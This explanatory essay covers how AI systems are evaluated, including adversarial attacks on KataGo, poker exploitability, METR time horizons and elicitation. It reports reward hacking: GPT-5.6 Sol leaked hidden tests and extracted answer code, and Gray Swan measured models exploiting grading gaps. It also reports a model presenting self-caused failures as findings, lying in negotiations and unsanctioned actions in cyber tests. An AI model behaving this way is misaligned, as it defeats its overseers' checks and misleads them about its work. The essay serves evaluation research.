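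KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents has to be judged separately. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him saying beforehand that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". His two wins in three games are also compatible with any win rate from 9% to 99% at that handicap. The 2022 adversary beat the version of KataGo available then without a handicap.

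### Poker programs that lose more than a player who always folds

Go players see the whole board, but poker players hide their cards, so a good poker player has to be unpredictable. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. Developers therefore judged their programs by playing them against each other.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute called local best response. It needs access to the program's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand. It works as follows:

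1. Begin with equal probabilities for all the hands the program might hold.
2. After each of the program's actions, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the program would make this bet with strong hands and rarely with weak ones, strong hands become more likely.
3. For each possible action, calculate the expected winnings on the assumption that nobody bets again, allowing for the chance that the program folds immediately.
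4. Take the action with the highest expected winnings, or fold if they are all negative.

The method plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than the best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on what the worst possible opponent would win.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from an annual poker competition, including the second- and third-placed programs in 2016. Poker researchers measure winnings and losses per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on average, a whole big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. Local best response won more than 3,180 against every program, so against its worst opponent each would lose at least four times as much as by folding every hand.

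The competition had not revealed how exploitable the programs were. Fewer than 24 units separated the top three in their matches. Slumbot, the runner-up, beat the third-placed Act1 but lost more to local best response, about 4,000 units compared with Act1's 3,300. *DeepStack* (2017) describes two strategies that tie when they play each other but differ vastly in exploitability. In the simpler limit version of the game, where researchers can compute exploitability exactly, they found no discernible relationship between it and head-to-head results.

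The bound also depends heavily on how the search works. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, local best response won 763 against Slumbot because it placed large bets too early. When the researchers made it wait until the third betting round, it won 3,763.

In another test, local best response played against a large program that took account of every card but had planned for only a few bet sizes. Restricted to those bet sizes, local best response lost 536 per hand, although an exact best response using them would have won 90. When it could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 per hand. Someone who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the program was hard to beat.

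### Language models with a predictable choice

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the simplest version, the winner earns twice as much as the loser, so the game has the same structure as the two doors. Each player's only unexploitable strategy is to choose each action with probability one half.

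When the models reasoned before answering, they hardly randomised. As the matching player in this version, every model chose the action listed first in the prompt in at least 96% of replies. Foster had reversed the order in half the prompts, so each action still received about half the choices overall. A tester who looked only at these totals would calculate an exploitability near zero, but the worst case depends on what the opponent can find out, and an opponent who knew the order could win almost every time.

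Foster then raised the matching player's prize for one of the two winning combinations. In equilibrium, this changes the other player's probabilities but leaves the matching player's at one half. With the highest prize, however, each of the six models chose, in at least 95% of its replies, the action that could earn it.

In many of the replies that Foster read, the model worked out the correct probabilities and then argued for a single action. Against an opponent in equilibrium, one such reply loses nothing on average, because both actions earn the same. But the policy as a whole is weak, because an opponent who has seen enough of the model's choices can predict the next one.

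In a separate task with no opponent, the models only had to follow stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, the models that reasoned chose the more likely action almost every time. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six switched actions between consecutive decisions at least 80% of the time, a habit that an opponent could also exploit.

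Access to a random-number generator almost eliminated the errors in the separate task, where the models nearly always used it. In the game, they could choose not to use it. To estimate how much an opponent could gain, Foster chose the opponent's best fixed action from half of the replies to each prompt and measured its earnings on the other half. Against four of the models, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Against Haiku and Luna, which drew random numbers for most of their decisions, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

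### Negotiation and opponents who sabotage themselves

In negotiation tests, researchers usually vary the opponent but don't search for the one a model would do worst against. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put nine language models into a small simulated market. Each competed with the same three rivals and negotiated with the same four kinds of counterpart, on 40 separate days in each role. Because every model faced the same opponents, the results are comparable, but none of those opponents had adapted to a particular model.

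*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) instead had every model negotiate with every other, as both buyer and seller. This showed which models led their opponents to accept deals that left those opponents worse off than no deal. A test with a single opponent would not reveal this.

A good average can also depend on opponents who believe what the model says. *PieArena* (2026), another set of negotiations between models, estimated how often each one lied, from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 negotiated competitively despite lying least. A model whose results rely on lies might do much worse against an opponent who checks its statements, though the lie rates alone don't show this.

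Searching for the worst opponent raises a new problem in negotiation, where both sides can gain or lose together. A counterpart who rejects every offer leaves any negotiator with what it would get without a deal, so the best and worst negotiators have the same worst-case value.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this problem in a game where two players collect coins. An ordinary adversary reduced every policy's reward to zero by not collecting any coins, which revealed nothing about the policies. The researchers then required the adversary to play in a way that would be best with some possible partner. The restricted adversary still reduced one policy's reward to 4.6, compared with 240 when that policy played with a copy of itself. It did so by exploiting the policy's reliance on players always moving around each other clockwise.

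The shop can restrict its search in a similar way. A customer who wants to waste the agent's time can always do so, but the shop is mainly worried about customers who want money they aren't owed. Testers would therefore reward the simulated customer for getting an undeserved refund, not for making the conversation fail.

### Solving a game estimated from runs

Testers who have several policies for each side can combine all their results in one analysis. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey this method, which researchers have used for auctions, markets and computer security:

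1. Choose a set of policies for each player, and treat each complete policy as a single option.
2. Run every combination many times and average each player's payoff.
3. Put the averages in a table, which is the estimated game.
4. Find an equilibrium of that game.

Suppose the doors in the simultaneous game stick as often as they did in the visible-lock example. The agent's estimated payoffs are then 0.9 for "right" when the keeper locks left (450 openings in 500 runs), 0.8 for "left" when the keeper locks right (400 in 500), and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, the agent tries left with probability 9/17, or 53%, and wins 42% of runs. It tries the less reliable door slightly more often because the keeper locks the more reliable one more often.

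The averages contain sampling errors, so a profile that is an equilibrium under them may not be one in the real game. But if every estimate is within ε of the true payoff, no player can gain more than 2ε by switching to another policy in the set, which makes the profile a 2ε-equilibrium.

To prove this, let *u* be a player's true expected payoff and *û* the estimate. Let σ be an equilibrium of the estimated game, and let σ′ be the same profile except that this player switches to another policy in the set.

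1. If players randomise among their policies, a profile's payoff is a weighted average of entries in the table. The weights are the same in both games, so the estimates for σ and σ′ are also within ε of the truth.
2. Therefore *u*(σ′) ≤ *û*(σ′) + ε.
3. Because σ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, switching doesn't help there, so *û*(σ′) ≤ *û*(σ).
4. By the first step again, *û*(σ) ≤ *u*(σ) + ε.
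5. Together these give *u*(σ′) ≤ *u*(σ) + 2ε.

The factor of two arises because the estimate may be too high for σ and too low for σ′. The same argument with the two games exchanged proves that every true equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated game. If testers list all the 2ε-equilibria of their table, the list will therefore include every true equilibrium.

In the sticking-door example, the margin is again 0.066 with 95% confidence, so neither player can gain more than about 0.13 by switching. Larger tables need more runs per entry because all the estimates must be accurate at once. With ten policies on each side, estimating every win rate to within five percentage points takes 1,659 runs for each of the 100 combinations under the Hoeffding bound, compared with 738 for a single rate.

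These guarantees are often far too cautious. In one small auction that Wellman and colleagues analyse, 20 runs per combination guaranteed only that each estimated payoff was within about 5.6 units of its true value, but a bidder could actually gain at most 0.01 by deviating from the estimated equilibrium. Testers can also save runs by dropping combinations once the results show that they are very unlikely to belong to an equilibrium.

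More runs don't test policies that are missing from the table. Suppose testers of the two-door game put two agents and only the first two of these keepers in the table.

| Agent's policy | Keeper always locks left | Keeper locks left 90% of the time | Keeper always locks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries right | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With only the first two keepers, the equilibrium pairs "always tries right" with the keeper who locks left 90% of the time. The payoffs are exact, so ε is 0 and no one can gain by switching within the set. But a keeper who always locks right would cut the agent's success rate from 90% to 0. Once the testers add this keeper as a third column, the agent's equilibrium policy is to toss a coin.

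Researchers try to fill such gaps by adding policies automatically. *COvolve* (2026) explains the best-known method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO solves the estimated game, trains a new best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, adds that policy to the table and repeats. If it starts with an agent that tries right and a keeper who locks left, it first adds a keeper who locks right and then an agent that tries left. In the resulting game, each side chooses left or right with equal probability, and no further policy improves on that.

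In a larger game, PSRO stops when training no longer finds an improvement, which doesn't prove that none exists. PSRO was one of the two population methods whose policies still lost about nine games in ten to a newly trained exploiter. With language-model agents, changing the prompt is enough to create a policy outside the table. A shop that has solved its refund game for every known fraud would therefore have to add each new story to the table and solve the game again.

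## Ability measured as the length of task an agent can complete

Success rates from different tests are hard to compare, because an agent that completes 60% of easy tasks may be weaker than one that completes 30% of hard ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts tasks on a common scale by timing how long skilled people take to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR's statistical model predicts a 50% chance of success.

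METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that how long a task takes experts strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. METR's chart of horizons against release dates then became famous. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for higher scores and investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is slowing down or speeding up.

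### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Choose self-contained tasks that a program can score. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled people to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If there are no reliable times, use an estimate.
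3. Run the agent on every task several times, currently six, and record each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and the horizon can depend on how they score those.
4. Fit a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length.
5. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If *t* is the length of a task, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

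This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. At *t* = *h* the probability is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

For each agent, METR picks the *h* and β that make the recorded results most probable. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. Alexander Barry explains in a March 2026 note for METR that each task is therefore weighted by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

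### A fit with invented numbers

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks at each of four lengths, and tries each task six times. These numbers are invented, and they fit the curve much better than real ones would.

| Task length | Successes in 18 runs | Observed rate | Curve with *h* = 2 hours, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 89% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 33% | 33% |
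| 16 hours | 2 | 11% | 11% |

The agent's 50% horizon is two hours, although no task in the test was two hours long. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

Now suppose a new version of the agent succeeds in 6 of the 18 runs on the 16-hour tasks and does as well as before on all other tasks. The best-fitting curve then has *h* of about 3 hours and β of about 0.67. The 50% horizon has risen by half, but the 80% horizon has fallen from 30 minutes to 23, even though the agent does no worse on any task. This happens because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can fit the extra successes on long tasks only by becoming flatter, which also lowers it at the short end.

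Results on tasks the agent usually fails can change the 80% horizon, so it is not a fully independent measurement. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, warned of this effect in a January 2026 note for METR.

METR calculates the uncertainty by resampling. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and runs within each task, and fits the curve to the resulting sample. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. In the invented example, if the three tasks at each length make up one family, about a third of the resamples contain no 16-hour tasks. In those resamples, the upper part of the curve depends on results from tasks of four hours or less.

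### The published estimates

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives five of the new estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version tested) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
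| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes.

In April, Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had twice the horizon of one released two months earlier, but the interval was too wide to tell whether progress had really sped up. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

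The upper limit is so high because testers need plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it well. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. She also gives a simpler summary of the results that doesn't require a curve. Of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

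In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. The longest horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days on the enlarged suite and 165 days on the old one. This difference reflects the choice of tasks more than the models, as do the large changes in individual models' horizons when the suite changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

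### What a 50% horizon leaves open

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

The horizon alone also does not show whether an agent always solves half of the tasks or solves each task in half of its attempts. Agents show both patterns. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

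Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how often repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail, across 26 models. This happened in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and success depended only on task length. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of task every day will therefore often find that it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and they can't predict which from the horizon.

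Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success threshold is a low bar and that a graph built on it does not address reliability at all. METR agrees that people cannot hand an agent every task shorter than its horizon, and Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if every agent had the same β, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and the two would grow at the same rate. METR fits β separately for each agent, but Barry found that a single shared value better predicted results on unseen task families. The data are too limited to show much about how reliability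 differs between agents.

Measuring a 99% horizon would take far more tasks. In the invented example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 73 seconds, although the agent never attempted a task shorter than 15 minutes. Kwa says METR would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths to measure it properly, which is close to the 299 flawless runs that support 99% reliability on one task. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If a scoring error made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

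### How much the analysis changes the answer

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Agents occasionally fail them anyway, and each such failure flattens the curve. Barry's March 2026 note for METR shows this effect with Opus 4.6. He changed the data to count every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. As in the invented example, the better record lowered one of the two figures. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

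Barry then tried other reasonable choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | From 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min for Opus 4.6 |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 25% to 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

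A model may have seen the answers to published tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The gain of nearly five hours in the estimate came almost entirely from a few tasks about optimising code or models, a kind of work Opus 4.6 is generally good at.

The last row of the table is the least certain. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's typical length, and 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. Barry concludes that his alternatives mostly stay within the published intervals and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of method.

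Nguyen and Fithian question the scale itself. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. To test this, they used item-response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. In their main model, the log-odds of success are

α − βθ,

where α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is the same for every AI. Difficulty depends on human time through a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and may also vary between task families and between individual tasks.

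The fitted spline is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that interval, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

On task families left out of the fitting, this model predicted results better than the best of METR's specifications on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the re-analysis barely changes their estimates.

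Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability α directly, after rescaling it, and got almost exactly METR's published chart. METR's figures may therefore measure relative ability well even where they are a poor guide to how many minutes of work an agent can do. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that difficulty may level off again among longer tasks. If one-day and one-week tasks are about equally hard for AIs, a small improvement could raise the horizon from a day to a week.

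*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times used to measure task length. METR excludes failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, the opposite direction from Barry's correction. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. One reason is that an error that multiplies all the task lengths by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, which doesn't change the growth rate. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

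### Tasks that differ from ordinary work

None of these corrections helps if the tasks are unlike the work people care about. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones:

- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements.
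- No task involves other autonomous agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few punish mistakes.

Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group of METR's peers.

METR has answered such criticism in general terms and concedes much of it. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of a program scoring it. METR also found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Kwa thinks companies can train on any task that a program can score, which makes it hard to build an automatic test that does not overstate what models can do.

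METR defends its human times by saying that most of its contractors attended a world top-100 university and that all are skilled in the relevant field. They are also new to each task, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. Kwa mainly argues that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even sizeable errors in task length would not change the doubling time much. He accepts a colleague's point that METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025, since most of the long tasks have only estimated times.

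This defence protects the claim that models are improving quickly at tasks of this kind. It does not answer Witkin's objection that other work may be different, because doing so would require evidence from other work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential. Models did less well on work that called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above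 the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures for the company's own research tasks.

| Estimated human time | Agents' success in March 2026 | Agents' success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By these figures, OpenAI's agents in October still failed more than half of the tasks that take its researchers two to four hours. On METR's suite, Opus 4.6 had reached a 12-hour horizon eight months earlier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do in real work, and that the gap between the charts and real work is growing.

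The comparison is limited because OpenAI estimated its task lengths in its own way and its researchers know their projects well, but it still supports Witkin on the level of ability. It also shows that success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so progress is rapid outside tidy benchmarks too. The kind of work affects success at least as much as its length does. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

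### Horizons and opponents

A horizon is a claim about a success rate averaged over many tasks. METR's original tasks include no other agents, so the horizon leaves out the opponent that makes strategic ability difficult. The simultaneous two-door game shows what would happen if METR added one. A person can play it in a few seconds, so it would be among the shortest tasks in the suite. But even the most capable agent wins only half its runs against a keeper who tosses a coin. Under METR's method, those losses would count as frequent failure at a trivial task and flatten the fitted curve. If the keeper always locked the left door, an agent that always tries the right door would earn full credit towards its horizon, even though its worst-case value is zero.

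Human time is also harder to define when there is an opponent. METR would have to time people's wins, but hardly anyone can beat KataGo at Go without a handicap unless they know the ring attack. The difficulty of the task depends on what players know about their opponent, so the time they spend at the board is a poor measure of it.

Averaging across tasks also hides differences between agents. Two agents with the same horizon may each solve a third of the four-hour tasks without solving any of the same ones. A bank that wants to know whether an agent could break into its network is asking about one task, not an average. The suite also lacks tasks that heavily punish mistakes, and an intruder on a closely watched network may not get away with more than one.

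Even a perfect record would cover only the conditions METR had set up, so a stricter success threshold would not make the horizon a guarantee. Testers could add opponents to each task and search for the one that most harms the agent's performance before fitting the curve. The resulting horizon would be an upper limit on what the agent can guarantee. KataGo's losses to trained adversaries suggest that this horizon could be far shorter than the ordinary one.

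## Tested performance, best performance and performance in use

A time horizon, like any other test score, describes one agent under one set of conditions. A bank that fears attackers wants to know how well the same model could do with the best possible agent built around it, while a shop wants to know how well its own agent will do with its own customers. Testers directly measure neither.

### Three success rates

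Let *p*(*s*, *e*) be a model's success rate with set-up *s* in setting *e*. The set-up includes the prompt, tools, harness, budget and any further training. The setting includes the task and the other parties.

- The test rate is *p*(*s*₀, *e*₀), where *s*₀ and *e*₀ are the testers' own set-up and setting.
- The best rate is the highest *p*(*s*, *e*₀) over all the set-ups that a given searcher could build.
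- The rate in use is the average of *p*(*s*, *e*) over the set-ups and settings in which people actually use the model.

Tested performance, best performance and performance in use can all differ in the visible-lock game. For example, a model might always try the right door when the prompt says only "open a door", but avoid the lock when the prompt mentions it.

| Quantity | Prompt | Keeper | Success rate |
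|---|---|---|---|
| Test rate | Doesn't mention the lock | Tosses a coin | 50% |
| Best rate | Mentions the lock | Tosses a coin | 100% |
| Rate in use | Doesn't mention the lock | Locks right 90% of the time | 10% |

The best success rate anyone could get from a model is at least as high as the tested agent's true rate, because the testers' set-up is one that anyone looking for the best agent could also build. AISI's agent succeeded in three of ten runs on The Last Ones, which gives an interval of 7% to 65% for its success rate. The lower end also applies to the best agent anyone could build from that model to attack that network, but the upper end applies only to the agent AISI tested.

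The rate in use can be higher or lower than the test rate. Inferring one from the other assumes that the conditions are similar, that the model behaves the same way in both, and that the scoring counts what users would count. Sometimes the conditions clearly differ. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, but Anthropic points out that AISI had disabled the safeguards that come with general-release models such as Fable 5. AISI had also deliberately given the agent internet access, which is no longer its standard practice. The test result is therefore not an estimate of how often Anthropic's customers would see such behaviour.

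### Elicitation as a search

Each set-up turns the model into an agent with its own policy, so elicitation searches the policies that someone can get from one model. A claim that a winning strategy exists also covers strategies that no prompt or training would make the model follow, so even a perfect search for the best rate could miss a winning strategy.

Changing only the harness can change an agent's score substantially. ShellBench tests agents on everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, so a test in only one harness could have put either model ahead. The choice of model usually mattered more than the harness, but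 the harness mattered more for stronger models.

Prompts can change the rate of unwanted behaviour too. In simulated tests by AISI, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra's rate fell substantially when researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. To find the worst case, a tester should therefore search for the prompts that make the behaviour most frequent, just as a tester of skill searches for the prompts that produce the best work.

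The token budget also limits what a test can find. For one set of cybersecurity measurements, AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, though it has used up to 100 million in experiments. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports AISI's view that the cap understates what the models can do, especially recent ones. AISI's warning doesn't compare scores at the two budgets, but a hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. If an agent has a 2% chance of finishing a task within 2.5 million tokens, 100 million tokens allow 40 fresh attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or 55%. An agent that can use its earlier work may do better.

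Further training changes the model itself and can extend the range of tasks it can do, but doesn't always. According to Shah, a later checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. Extra practice made Qwen3.8-27B more dependable on business tasks but hardly changed the share it solved at least once in 20 attempts.

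The best result is partly luck, as it is in a search for strong opponents. Suppose testers try 20 prompts, ten runs each, and the agent's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The chance that at least one prompt will score 8 out of 10 or better is still two in three, so testers need to run the best-scoring prompt again and count only the new runs.

### When a failed search is evidence of inability

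If an agent fails every run, testers can apply the zero-failure bound to its success rate instead of its failure rate. After 100 failures in 100 runs, the success rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the set-up tested. To conclude that the model can't do the task with any set-up, testers need to know how likely their search was to find one that works, if one exists.

Let *g* be the probability, before the search, that a set-up exists with which the model does the task reliably. Let *d* be the probability that the search would find such a set-up if there is one. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

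*g*(1 − *d*) / [*g*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *g*].

With *g* = 50%, the result depends strongly on *d*.

| Chance that the search would find the ability (*d*) | Chance that the ability exists after the search fails |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A thousand runs with one poor prompt can leave *d* close to zero. Testers can estimate *d* roughly through a rehearsal in which one team chooses a model with a known skill that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and a second team tries to find that skill. They can also check whether scores are still rising as they increase the budget. If so, the search ended too early to provide much evidence of inability.

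The reasons an agent fails also matter. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this as a flaw in the set-up. Human testers can make the same mistake if they count failures caused by broken tools, refusals or exhausted budgets as inability.

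A more informative failure comes from InnovationEval, an early test of whether agents can discover a new machine-learning technique. Epoch AI asked agents to match the gains from a recent human invention, a training method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best efforts reached only 15% of those gains, although the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The large budget makes a lack of resources a less likely explanation. But the test covered only one invention, and agents might do better at finding others.

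The strength of the evidence also depends on the resources of whoever tries next. If testers with a week and a fixed harness fail to elicit a capability, that is reassuring about attackers with similar means, but much less so about a group that can work on the problem for a year or train the model further.

### Eleven hours or 270 hours

Everything so far assumes that a recorded success is a real one. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the result depended mainly on how it scored cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other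 public model it had tested with the same harness.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 runs, fails honestly in 20 and cheats successfully in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if testers discard the cheating runs. If the testers then close the loophole and the honest runs stay the same, the agent might fail all 40 runs in which it used to cheat, or succeed in all of them, so its new success rate could be anything from 40% to 80%. It would be 67% only if the agent succeeded as often in those 40 runs as in the other 60.

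Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated is unlikely to give a fair measure of its ability if the agent cheats mostly when it is stuck. The method resembles Harding and Sharadin's proposal to count only outputs directed at the task, and, as they warned, it may leave few attempts to count. After discarding such runs, METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat. Rewriting the instructions could therefore change the horizon under the usual rule, even if the model were no more skilled.

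Testers can't apply one standard correction for cheating, because models differ too much in how often they cheat. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploited gaps in the grading across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If testers ignored cheating, a ranking of these models could partly reflect how often each one cheats.

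A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee that the agent does what its user wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user meant. This is one commentator's judgement, but it is compatible with Gray Swan's result, because an agent can satisfy a badly written marking scheme without exploiting any bug.

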